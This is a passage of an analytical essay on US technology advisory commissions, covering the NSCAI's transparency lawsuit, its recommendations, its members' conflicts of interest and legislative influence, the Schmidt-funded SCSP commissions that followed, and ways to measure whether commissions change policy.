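After this defeat, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under FACA, so the commission had no duty to open its meetings. The second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), rejected this argument on 1 June. McFadden explained that federal law has two definitions of an agency. The older one covers bodies with real power of their own, which the commission lacked because it could neither make binding decisions nor force anyone to testify. Congress widened the definition in 1974, but only for freedom of information. The commission met only the wider definition, so it could be an advisory committee as well. Congress could also have exempted it from FACA in 2018, or in 2019 when it extended the commission's life,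 but did not.

The commission held its first public meeting online on 20 July 2020, as EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020) records. The commissioners had first met 16 months earlier. The suit ended in July 2021 with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees.

The NSCAI later described itself as "committed to transparency" and cited five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 released pages and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Most of this disclosure resulted from the lawsuit. EPIC counted more than 200 private meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others before the first public one. The members received classified briefings, which justified some secrecy but would not explain closing every meeting for more than a year.

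Whether openness changed the advice is less clear. The working-group papers that EPIC obtained in May 2020 mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once, and the final report had much more on privacy, including proposals for stronger impact assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems. But the commission asked for public comments three days before the June ruling, and it had already recommended privacy safeguards for COVID-19 contact tracing. Pressure from the case may have mattered as much as the open meetings.

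### The final report

The commission approved its final report in public on 1 March 2021. It ran to more than 750 pages, and its most quoted sentence was "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners thought that China already matched the United States in some areas of AI, was ahead in some applications, and could become the world's leading AI power within a decade. They wanted the American military and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with staff who understood the technology and had the data and software to use it.

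The NSCAI's picture of Chinese AI rested largely on evidence that anyone could examine, unlike the Gaither committee's account of Soviet missiles. Chinese researchers published their papers, Chinese companies sold their products, and the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the NSCAI risked assuming that China would achieve whatever its government had planned, while the Gaither committee had assumed that the Soviet Union would build whatever its factories could produce.

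The commission wanted civilian funding for AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. Schmidt and Work expected the whole programme, including chip factories and digital infrastructure, to cost the federal government hundreds of billions of dollars.

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because it did not expect Russia or China to honour one. But it wanted a clear public commitment that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. EPIC objected that the commission opposed the ban and proposed no binding limits on AI for Congress to enact.

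The table shows the main proposals, who among the commissioners or their companies could have gained, and what happened.

| Proposal | Who could gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by fiscal 2026 | Research institutes and universities; cloud companies indirectly | Roughly $3 billion a year by the middle of the decade |
| A national research resource to give academics computing power and data | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | A pilot from January 2024, partly with capacity that companies donated |
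| Shared cloud and data systems for the military | The same four | A Pentagon contract of up to $9 billion, split among all four, in December 2022 |
| Subsidies for chip factories, including a 40% tax credit | Cloud companies, as buyers of chips; Schmidt and Louie, as investors | $52 billion and a 25% credit in 2022; Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 |
| Green cards for foreign science and engineering PhDs from American universities | Every technology employer | In a House bill, but dropped from the final 2022 law |
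| A digital service academy to train civil servants | No obvious gain for the companies | Never created |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment for China | No obvious gain; a possible loss for chip investors | US controls from October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Nobody in particular | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024 |

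The cloud proposals fit the members' interests best. The Pentagon later split its cloud contract among the four companies that had executives on the commission. This is less suspicious than it looks, because the Pentagon had begun planning a large cloud contract in 2017, before the commission existed, and these were the four largest American suppliers. Any competent panel would probably have told the military to use more cloud computing, but one without those executives might have thought harder about the drawbacks of the government depending on their companies.

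The executives also recommended a digital service academy, even though it could have reduced their companies' business, because a government with more engineers of its own needs contractors less. Congress ignored this proposal, as it did some others.

### Schmidt's investments and the replies

Most of the criticism concerned the chairman, Schmidt. Guyer reported that he had invested millions of dollars in more than half a dozen national-security start-ups while advising the government to buy more of what they sold. The best-documented case is Rebellion Defense, which former Pentagon technologists founded in 2019 to build AI software for the military. Schmidt's venture firm invested a month after he left Alphabet's board, and he joined Rebellion's board. The company's website linked to his Defense Innovation Board profile instead of giving a biography. In November 2020, Rebellion won an Air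 Force contract to build a data-sharing network.

The Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence, also lists a $14.5 million contract that the Pentagon's research agency awarded while Schmidt chaired the NSCAI. It went to Duality Technologies, an encryption company that a Schmidt-backed firm had invested in. In October 2022 the broadcaster CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and organisations connected to him while he was chairman, but found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. Two months later, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to Austin on Eric Schmidt's Defense Advisory Board Conflicts of Interest* (2022) cited CNBC's investigation and reminded the secretary of defense that his department was responsible for checking its advisers' interests against the ethics laws.

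Schmidt's private foundation also put $17 million into an investment with links to Chinese AI in 2019, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. The group, which investigates technology companies, presents this as hypocrisy. The investment could equally suggest that his warnings about China did not simply reflect his financial interests, although $17 million is a trivial sum for a man worth tens of billions.

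Schmidt declined to speak to Guyer. In 2023 his spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that he had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". Work told Guyer that the members watched for conflicts at their meetings and made sure they did not stray into "improper discussions of particular commercial interests". Guyer also thought it looked bad that the commission used Gmail and Google Drive, and a spokesperson answered that the staff had chosen them without consulting Schmidt.

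These replies may all be true, but they don't answer the main criticism. Schmidt could gain from a report that urged the Pentagon to buy AI from start-ups even if nobody discussed Rebellion Defense by name. The ethics rules allowed this, so complying with them proves little about whether his interests affected the advice. But Schmidt had been pressing the Pentagon to adopt AI for years before Rebellion existed, and he may have invested in such companies because he believed his own advice.

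In his *Letter from the Executive Director* in the final report, Bajraktari offers a different defence, although he does not mention conflicts of interest. He writes that, as long as people were willing to talk, the staff "met with anyone who thinks about AI, works with AI, and develops AI", and that nearly all of them agreed that investing more was urgent. Wide consultation does guard against a chairman's bias, but people who develop AI for a living could be expected to favour more investment in it. The consultation also seems to have been less open than he suggests, since EPIC, which thinks about AI and was very willing to talk, had to sue.

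### From the report into law

From March 2020, before its final report, the commission sent Congress recommendations every few months, in time for the yearly defence bill. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law in January 2021, included several of them. One provision put the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the deputy secretary of defense, close to the commission's proposal that the center's director report to the secretary.

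The clearest evidence of the commission's influence is in the defence act for fiscal 2023, in which Congress told the White House budget office to consider a named NSCAI paper, on the responsible development and use of AI, when it wrote guidance for federal agencies. The commission claimed in a September 2021 tweet that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", but that is much weaker evidence, since most bills never become law.

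The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the largest result credited to the commission. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* traces the act's history through lobbying records, letters and emails. In 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer drafted a plan for $100 billion of technology research and said he had "received input" from Schmidt. The resulting bill, the Endless Frontier Act, died in committee in 2020. In April 2021 Schmidt and a group of former officials wrote to President Biden in support of the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it a week later. That summer, Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting a larger version through the Senate. Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments drew on the commission's recommendations.

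This is good evidence that the commission had influence in the Senate, but the group wrongly treats the chip subsidies as part of Schmidt's bill. The subsidies came from a separate bill that Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced in June 2020. Congress approved that programme in the fiscal 2021 defence act but did not fund it until 2022. In between, a worldwide shortage of chips stopped car factories, and the chip companies lobbied hard for the money. Congress would probably have subsidised chip factories without the NSCAI, but the commission gave legislators a national-security argument, from a bipartisan source, for helping a profitable industry.

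One commissioner's activities in the same months show why critics were uneasy. On 4 August 2021, almost two months before the commission ended, Gilman Louie met Christopher McGuire, a White House adviser who had until recently worked on the commission's staff. White House emails show they had been discussing America's Frontier Fund, a new investment fund that sought to manage government money for technologies such as chips. Louie became its president. The fund told the Tech Transparency Project that it had consulted various experts before it was founded, had not lobbied for the CHIPS Act and had not applied for money under it. The Schmidt Family Foundation, meanwhile, held shares in Nvidia, Micron and several other chip companies.

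### Has China overtaken the United States?

The commission's forecast of China taking the lead runs to about 2031, so it cannot be fully judged yet. A little over halfway through that period, the United States is still narrowly ahead. On 3 December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compared the benchmark scores of models that anyone can download with those of the best closed models, which users can reach only through their makers. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, had found a gap about twice as wide in cybersecurity.

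Neither study measures exactly what the commission predicted. Both compare downloadable models with closed ones, which amounts to comparing China with the United States only because the leading downloadable models happen to be Chinese and the leading closed ones American. They also leave out models that companies have not released. Being the world's leading AI power would presumably depend on chips, military use and the wider economy as well as benchmark scores. The commission never said how to weigh these, so people will still be able to argue in 2031 about whether it was right.

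There is less doubt that China has been catching up. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a public ranking based on users' votes, shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% a year later. The commission was right to take Chinese laboratories seriously, and people who thought in 2021 that China could only copy were wrong. But China missed the timetable that Schmidt quoted in 2017, under which it would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. Like the Soviet Union with its missiles, it moved more slowly than its ambitions suggested.

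The U.S. response also makes the warning harder to judge. The government followed the commission's advice on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as well. Since then, Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. If China fails to take the lead by 2031, the commission can say that its warning worked. The Gaither committee could not make that argument, because the Soviet Union lacked the missiles the committee had predicted even before the United States had done much in response.

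### Chips, money and military readiness

The warning about chips has held up best. The commission warned that the United States relied on Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese coast, for nearly all of the most advanced chips. Anyone could confirm this from company reports, and the AI boom has since made those chips far more valuable. TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, began producing advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, but it still starts each new generation in Taiwan. The commission also set a goal of keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Whether the country has met that goal depends on whether one counts every chip a factory can make or only those it can make cheaply and in quantity.

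The commission's argument about research money has held up worst. The Biden administration's request of $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2022 nearly met the first target, but the doubling never happened, and Congress never came near $32 billion a year. The United States kept its lead anyway, because companies paid for it. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects, much of it on AI data centres. Federal grants may still matter for basic research, training scientists and work that no company would fund. But even with executives from three of those companies on the panel, the commission greatly overestimated how much the country's position depended on federal research budgets.

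The military was not "AI-ready" by 2025 in the sense the commission intended. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not yet defined or identified its AI workforce. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2024, far below the $8 billion target. Its fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that figure is not comparable to the target because it covers drones and other hardware as well as research.

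Several other warnings were correct but too vague to deserve much credit. The commission expected adversaries to use AI in cyberattacks, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The commission gave no date or scale for such attacks, so almost any incident would have confirmed the prediction. The same applies to its warnings about disinformation.

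The commissioners were least prepared for the kind of AI that was about to arrive. In a draft carried by Inside Cybersecurity, they expected many of the most important effects to come from using existing algorithms, "some more than a decade old". That view was soon outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 20 months after the final report, and most of what has since alarmed or impressed governments has come from new and much larger models. Yet Horvitz and Moore knew as much about machine learning as almost anyone in public life, and Microsoft already had a large stake in OpenAI. The commissioners also thought that AI would not belong only to "big states and big tech", which was half right. Powerful models are now free to download, but nearly all of the best ones come from well-funded companies in the United States and China.

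## Who pays for the AI commissions that followed?

Eric Schmidt's philanthropy pays for the most active of these commissions, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which took on much of the NSCAI's staff in October 2021. The SCSP has since set up its own commissions on fusion, quantum technology and robotics and, with the chipmaker NVIDIA, a task force on work. Companies that could gain from the advice have seats on all four, although many of the task force's recommendations do little for NVIDIA. The members' names are public, but it is harder to find out who paid for a particular report.

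### From the NSCAI to the SCSP

The NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private project to continue its work and extend it to other technologies, with the NSCAI's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, as chief executive. A footer to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund, another private foundation. Schmidt was therefore both chairman and sponsor, much as Nelson Rockefeller had been in the 1950s.

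The resemblance was deliberate. According to slides from an SCSP presentation, Henry Kissinger suggested his own project for Rockefeller as the model. Kissinger, who was then 98 and about to publish a book on AI with Schmidt, said in the 2021 announcement that the country was at "a similar historical moment". The title of the SCSP's first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), is very like that of the Rockefeller panel's *The Mid-Century Challenge to U.S. Foreign Policy*.

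One of SCSP's staff pages lists 23 people below the chief executive, and 14 of them came from the NSCAI, including the chief of staff, general counsel and head of communications. The chief of staff, Angela Ponmakha, had been the federal officer who made sure that the NSCAI complied with FACA, which does not cover SCSP.

The board's other four members were Robert Work, the NSCAI's vice chair; Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, both former national security officials; and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the NSCAI. The SCSP's list of expert advisers includes four more NSCAI commissioners (Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz and Mignon Clyburn) and the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman.

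The SCSP has teams for defence, intelligence, foreign policy, the economy, governance, talent and technology. Its publications include a series of memos to the president, a scorecard of the technology competition with China, and *Offset-X*, a military strategy in the tradition of the one Work promoted at the Pentagon. Schmidt has also written on AI outside the project, including as a co-author of the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*.

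Keeping the team together was valuable because a statutory commission usually loses its staff just when Congress begins to ask what the recommendations mean. Abigail Kukura, an SCSP director, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that the group had enjoyed "a receptive audience in government" since its time at the NSCAI. A private foundation now benefits from an audience won through work that Congress paid for.

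A private foundation must publish an annual tax return that shows its spending, top salaries and large donors' names, although an ordinary charity can withhold the names of its donors. The return covers the whole organisation, so it need not show what one commission cost or what a partner company contributed by lending employees. Tax law also penalises private foundations for spending to influence legislation, but it makes an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A report that takes a position on a bill can still qualify if it sets out the facts fully and fairly. A commission is therefore one of the safer things for a foundation to fund if it wants to change what Congress does.

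SCSP's *What We Do* calls 2025 to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future". It argues that several technologies are changing the world at once, that rivalry with China and Russia is growing, and that America's margin for error is shrinking. All three may be true, but none explains why the window should close in 2030 rather than 2027 or 2040. The date matches the Chinese government's target for leading the world in AI, but a target is weak evidence of when China will lead. The SCSP also doesn't specify what the United States would be unable to do in 2031, so it will be hard to tell whether the claim was right.

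### Ten billion dollars for fusion

No power plant yet generates electricity from fusion. The SCSP's fusion commission published a preliminary report in February 2025 and its main report in October. Its co-chairs were Bajraktari and two senators, the Republican James Risch and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The ten commissioners named in SCSP (2025) included the chief executives of Helion Energy and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, two of the best-funded fusion companies. Other members included the directors of two national laboratories that do fusion research and a partner in the venture capital firm DCVC. SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Announces Four Commissioners Joining Fusion Commission* introduced Paul Dabbar as a company chief executive, but by October he was deputy secretary of commerce and the commission listed him as "emeritus".

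The commission asked the government for $10 billion to pay for research facilities, expand existing programmes that help companies commercialise fusion, and add a new tier to a federal scheme that rewards companies for reaching technical milestones. The new tier would reduce the financial risk of building demonstration plants. Commonwealth was already in the milestone scheme, and the national laboratories could expect a share of the research money.

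The commission also set a goal of starting construction on more than one industry-led demonstration plant by the end of 2028. Anyone will be able to check whether this goal is met, which isn't true of the SCSP's critical window. But the goal is close to what companies on the panel already intended to do. Helion had begun work in July 2025 on a site in Washington, Cantwell's home state, and Commonwealth was planning a plant in Virginia. The commission presented the goal as more ambitious than its earlier one of beginning to build the first commercial plant within the decade. The new goal has an earlier deadline and covers more plants, but they only have to be demonstration plants.

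The commission cited China as the reason to spend the money soon. It estimated that China had mobilised at least $6.5 billion for fusion since 2023, and perhaps as much as $13 billion, using figures from an article by the SCSP itself. The estimate could still be right, and large construction projects are easier to observe from outside than Soviet missile plans were. But the range is wide and comes from the body requesting the money, so it needs an independent check. The commission did acknowledge that the United States was ahead in fusion science and private investment, so it did not exaggerate the threat in every respect.

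Less than a month after industry leaders asked Congress for more fusion money, the commission made much the same request with two senators' approval. Andrew Holland, who runs the Fusion Industry Association and advised the commission, said the senators' approval "speaks a lot more than just industry saying we have to do this" (Camacho, Marshall and Portuondo, 2025, *Bipartisan panel calls on US to inject $10B into fusion power*).

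None of this shows that $10 billion is too much. Fusion needs expensive shared facilities that no single company is likely to build, and the people who know what a plant requires mostly work for the companies and laboratories on the panel. A panel without them would have known less, but it would have been freer to say that the companies' investors should pay more of the cost.

### Quantum computers and robots

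The SCSP announced two more commissions in March 2026. The table compares them with the fusion commission, leaving out the co-chairs' employers.

| Commission | Senators who co-chair it | Companies and investors on it | Other members' employers | What the advice would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Risch, Cantwell | Helion, Commonwealth, DCVC, Marvell | Two national laboratories, the grid operator PJM, the U.S. Energy Association, the Hoover Institution, the Commerce Department | $10 billion for research, company programmes and demonstration plants |
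| Quantum | Todd Young, Ben Ray Luján | IonQ, IBM, Google, SandboxAQ, Quantum Corridor, Playground Global | Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, DARPA, In-Q-Tel, the University of Maryland | Aims: training, hardware, supply chains and early government uses |
| Robotics | Ted Budd, Elissa Slotkin | NVIDIA, AMD, General Motors, Boston Dynamics, FANUC America, Intrinsic, Path Robotics, Mytra, Playground Global, a16z | Ohio State, Michigan, MIT, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Aims: public and private investment, training, and targets for using robots |

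SCSP asked the quantum commission to write a national strategy. One of its aims is to identify "near-term deployments" that combine quantum and conventional computers. These could give companies such as IonQ and IBM a government customer before the technology can earn much elsewhere. An official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sits on the commission with people from companies that compete for the agency's money. Two of the laboratories are in Luján's state, New Mexico.

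Schmidt's own interests are also closer to this commission's subject than they were to the NSCAI's. Jack Hidary, one of the commissioners, runs SandboxAQ, which Google's parent spun off in 2022. Schmidt, who chairs the body that sponsors the commission, became SandboxAQ's chairman at the time and invested in it. The weak conflict-of-interest laws that covered him as an NSCAI commissioner do not cover advice from a private foundation.

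The third body, the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, could be mistaken for a commission created by Congress. The words "National Security Commission" come from the NSCAI's name, two serving senators co-chair it, and it met on Capitol Hill. SCSP (2026) announced that the commission would be "the primary architect" of a national robotics strategy, although nobody in government had assigned it that role.

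Martijn Rasser, an SCSP vice president, said in *SCSP launches National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing* (Demaitre, 2026) that the SCSP alone led and paid for the commission. He said an interim report would be published in late 2026 and a final one in March 2027, with briefings on both for officials, companies and academics, though no agency has to respond to them.

Besides the co-chairs, the commission has 14 members, ten of whom work for companies or run or advise investment firms. FANUC, Boston Dynamics and Path Robotics make robots or the systems that control them, while NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips. General Motors would buy robots, so it would gain from cheap ones, including foreign ones, while American robot makers might prefer protection. Two of the companies, Path Robotics and Mytra, were founding members of Robots for America, an industry coalition that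 began in May 2026. The coalition wants the government to treat robotics as a central part of industrial policy, which is close to the commission's purpose.

Some members of Congress have been trying to create a statutory commission on robotics. Three House members introduced a bill in February 2026, and four senators, including Young, who co-chairs the SCSP's quantum commission, introduced a companion in June (Demaitre, 2026, *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress*). The proposed body would study competitiveness, supply chains, foreign policies and the workforce, so it would cover much of the same ground as the SCSP's robotics commission. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, who sits on the private commission, nevertheless called a congressional one "a key step" towards a national strategy, which suggests he thought a mandate from Congress would add something.

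### The task force with NVIDIA

In October 2025, Schmidt and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, directed their organisations to set up a task force on AI and the future of work. NVIDIA's chips train and run most advanced AI models, so the company gains from almost anything that increases the use of AI. According to SCSP's announcement, NVIDIA would contribute technical expertise and SCSP would contribute its knowledge of policy. The partners did not say how they would divide the costs.

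SCSP (2026) named four co-chairs: Bajraktari; Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of NVIDIA; and the senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. Of the seven other members, only Chan Park, a policy chief at OpenAI, worked for an AI company. The rest included Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary; Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana; the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson; and Griffiths from the NSCAI. The group was more varied than the robotics commission, and while Raimondo was in office, her department had stopped NVIDIA from selling its best chips to China.

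None of the members of the panel on the future of work came from a trade union, which is odd given that the Rockefeller project and the Carnegie commission on television both included trade unionists.

The task force published its first findings in May in SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The co-chairs wrote that they had "strong reason to believe" that AI could mostly help workers rather than replace them, if governments and employers made the right choices. They also acknowledged that entry-level jobs had shrunk in some industries, though economists disagreed about how much AI was to blame.

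SCSP's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December, two months late, and was more guarded. The task force found no mass unemployment from AI but thought the future effect unclear and recommended preparing for bad outcomes. It proposed that the government set labour-market thresholds in advance and expand help for workers if the data crossed them. This is a good way to deal with an uncertain forecast, and the Gaither committee's timetable had no such thresholds.

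According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the SCSP cited a May estimate that about 45% of workers used generative AI and that it assisted with 6.3% of working hours. An August update had already lowered these figures to 40.5% and 5.3%. The difference is too small to change any recommendation, but the older figures overstate how widely workers use the technology that NVIDIA supplies.

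The report has 19 recommendations: one on data, three on access to AI, six on education, and nine on helping workers adapt and sharing the gains. The table sorts the main ones by their likely effect on NVIDIA.

| Likely effect on NVIDIA | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| More use of AI computing | Expand the National Science Foundation's AI computing hubs; subsidise AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses; provide AI tools through rural schools, libraries and job-training centres |
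| More people who can use AI | Teach AI in schools; require AI literacy for every graduate |
| Little direct effect | A Labor Department partnership to collect better data; paid work experience in degrees; skills-based hiring; a Civilian Technology Service Academy; paid residencies for new workers; more earn-and-learn programmes; changes to unemployment insurance; aid for workers whom AI displaces; portable learning accounts; help with relocation |
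| A possible cost | An AI Prosperity Fund, perhaps financed partly from the AI sector's revenue |

The recommendations on access to AI all serve NVIDIA's interests, since more accounts and computing hubs increase demand for chips. That does not make them bad policy, because a library in a poor county may well need help to offer AI tools. The task force wanted industry and philanthropy to lead the scheme for subsidised accounts, so companies would bear some of the cost, though free credits are also a common way to win customers.

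Most of the other proposals would do little for NVIDIA's sales. Help for displaced workers does protect the whole industry by making AI more acceptable to the public, but so would almost any help for workers, including what a panel of trade unionists would probably have proposed. A critic would have a stronger case if the task force had avoided measures that could cost the industry money, but it did not avoid them entirely.

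The AI Prosperity Fund would pay for training, support for workers changing jobs, and programmes that help employers keep staff. The money could come partly from AI-sector revenue, which is the closest the task force's report comes to a proposal against the interests of its backers in the industry. But the task force gave no amount or mechanism, and it also suggested redirecting existing workforce funds or using other government revenue, so NVIDIA's co-founder could endorse the idea without committing the company to pay anything.

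Five years after Congress ignored the NSCAI's proposal for a technology academy, a task force that included the NSCAI's former executive director and one of its commissioners proposed a similar one. This continuity mattered because the NSCAI, a public commission, had closed in 2021 and could not have renewed the proposal itself.

### The same people on several panels

In June 2026, while the task force was still working, Raimondo and Holcomb also launched RAISE US, a non-profit that will test ways to retrain workers in four states. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it began with more than $500 million and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says two dozen companies and philanthropies are behind it. A public fund for retraining could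 support programmes like the one RAISE US runs. Readers of the task force's report should know about this institutional interest, though it isn't evidence of personal gain.

Raimondo co-chairs another panel on nearly the same question, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, with Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the more liberal Urban Institute launched it in June 2026. Over a year, commissioners from business, labour, academia and government are to write plans for several possible futures. If their advice resembles the NVIDIA task force's, the agreement will be weaker confirmation than it looks, because Raimondo sits on both panels.

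On its website, the workforce commission invites "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors" to support it. A commission that raises money while it works can gain new sponsors after its members are chosen and its direction is apparent. The hosts could address this by publishing each gift with its date. Having two hosts with opposed politics is a safeguard against partisan bias, but a much weaker one against corporate influence, because companies give to think tanks on both sides.

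The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, published *US Leadership in the Age of AI*, the final report of its own AI commission, in June 2026. The commission called itself the first effort "of its scale and ambition" since the release that spring of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. It wanted "a new model of public and private partnership". For a technology company, partnership can mean contracts, subsidies or a say in the rules, and these deserve very different levels of scrutiny.

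The commission also stated that its findings did not represent the view of any one person or organisation. Such disclaimers are common and let a varied group publish together, but they make it hard to know what a particular member endorsed. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, publishes a yearly list of its donors, grouped by the size of their gifts. The list includes companies and foreign governments, but it does not necessarily show who paid for a particular commission.

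All these bodies wrote that there was little time left to act. The Atlantic Council described a "narrowing" window, and the NVIDIA task force preferred action within 12 to 24 months. The workforce commission had the best reason for its deadline, because it wanted to reach candidates before they settled their platforms for the next presidential election, which has a fixed date.

### Would a public commission be better?

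The Economy of the Future Commission Act would create a publicly funded alternative to the private panels. FACA would normally cover a public commission that advised the executive branch, and federal conflict-of-interest law might also apply to the commission's members. Any bill for a new commission will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the next Congress meets.

The best argument for the private bodies is that they can start work quickly. The SCSP announced its robotics commission on 17 March 2026 and had held a full meeting by 10 April. The NSCAI did not meet until about seven months after Congress created it, and the House bill for a public robotics commission had not passed four months after its introduction. If the technology changes as quickly as AI has, a report that arrives two years late may be useless. Private money also spares taxpayers the cost, and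 can keep experts working on a subject after Congress has lost interest.

Speed is less valuable if the panel reaches the wrong people or asks too narrow a question. The SCSP chooses subjects in which it thinks the United States must beat China, then invites many of the companies that would do the work. It doesn't have to include a critic who thinks the government should spend less or regulate more. A privacy group could sue the NSCAI for its papers and win, but would have no such claim against the SCSP.

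Having senators as members makes this more serious. They can judge whether a proposal could pass, and voters can remove them, which is more accountability than most private panels have. But they also lend the authority of public office to a request for money that could benefit other members' companies, and the sponsor, rather than Congress, has set the terms. Senators could ask for more in return for joining, such as a public record of who paid and what each member owns. The law allows private commissions to disclose these things, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund published the cost of its own project.

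## How can one tell whether a commission changed policy?

A commission has changed policy if its report led officials to do something they would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what officials would have done without the report, so commissions tend to publish how many of their recommendations later appear in law or policy. These counts usually overstate influence. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is often called the most successful recent statutory commission. By its successor's count, the government had fully implemented 48% of the commission's main recommendations in 2024 but only 35% a year later. There is a strong case that the commission brought about one important reform, the creation of a national cyber director.

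### What an adoption count leaves out

Officials may have planned a measure before any commission recommended it. Obama, for example, had planned extra money for medical countermeasures before the biodefence panel reported. Congress may also pass a measure that an agency then carries out only on paper. And a crisis can produce both the commission's report and the reform. The Gaither committee reported five weeks after Sputnik, so the report's effect is hard to separate from the satellite's.

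Suppose a commission makes 100 recommendations and announces five years later that the government has adopted 60 of them. These numbers are invented.

| | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptions that the commission announces | | 60 |
| Already in draft bills before the commission reported | 20 | 40 |
| Restated existing policy, such as continuing to work with allies | 15 | 25 |
| Became law but never received any money | 10 | 15 |

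The commission's announcement is true, but by this count the commission can have caused at most 15 of the 60 adoptions. Even 15 may be too many, if a disaster would have forced some of those changes without a report. It may also be too few, because a commission can revive a bill that has sat in committee for ten years, and excluding that bill would leave out the commission's main achievement. The count also treats a new government department and a new training course as equal. The subtraction therefore only helps identify which recommendations to examine more closely.

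The result also depends on when one counts. In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The new Bush administration largely ignored its report, as the political scientist Jordan Tama recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011). Someone counting in August 2001 would therefore have found almost nothing. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security.

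### Why the Gaither report did not move the agencies

In *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, Morton Halperin followed one report through the government to see who had the power to act on it. After the panel briefed Eisenhower in November 1957, officials divided its recommendations into groups, and the agencies concerned wrote papers on them for a series of National Security Council meetings. The departments whose plans the panel had criticised could therefore answer each point, and most of the strategic ideas were already familiar to them. By then, several panel members, including Gaither, had returned to their civilian jobs.

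Eminent members could not make up for this, because they had no authority over any department. Only the President could overrule the agencies. Eisenhower was unwilling, at least on spending, and Halperin cited Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) on the trouble that even a willing president would have had.

Halperin compared the Gaither report with NSC 68, the 1950 paper on rearmament, because both had ignored the budget level set by the President. NSC 68 reached the National Security Council just before the Korean War, and Truman initialled it just after the war began. His administration could then say that its extra spending followed a long-range plan drawn up in peacetime. Halperin thought the Gaither report could have played the same part if Sputnik had led Eisenhower to raise the defence budget substantially. This seems right, and it means that a plan and a shock are not enough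 without a president who wants to use them. Halperin was less fair in writing that the panel had not considered domestic economic factors. The report, which he had not seen, discusses national output and taxes.

Some of the members then tried to win support outside the White House. Two weeks after the council meeting, William Foster, the panel's co-director, spoke at a confidential session for a business group, which published the proceedings as *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958). In December the *Washington Post* printed a long account of the secret report, and Senator Joseph Clark told the Senate that the article gave the major findings accurately. Halperin concluded that the leaks came from inside the administration as well as from the panel. This is plausible, because officials who already wanted a larger budget could use the report to argue for one. Halperin called the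 report's supporters a "pro-spending cluster", but thought most of them cared about the proposals and not about spending for its own sake.

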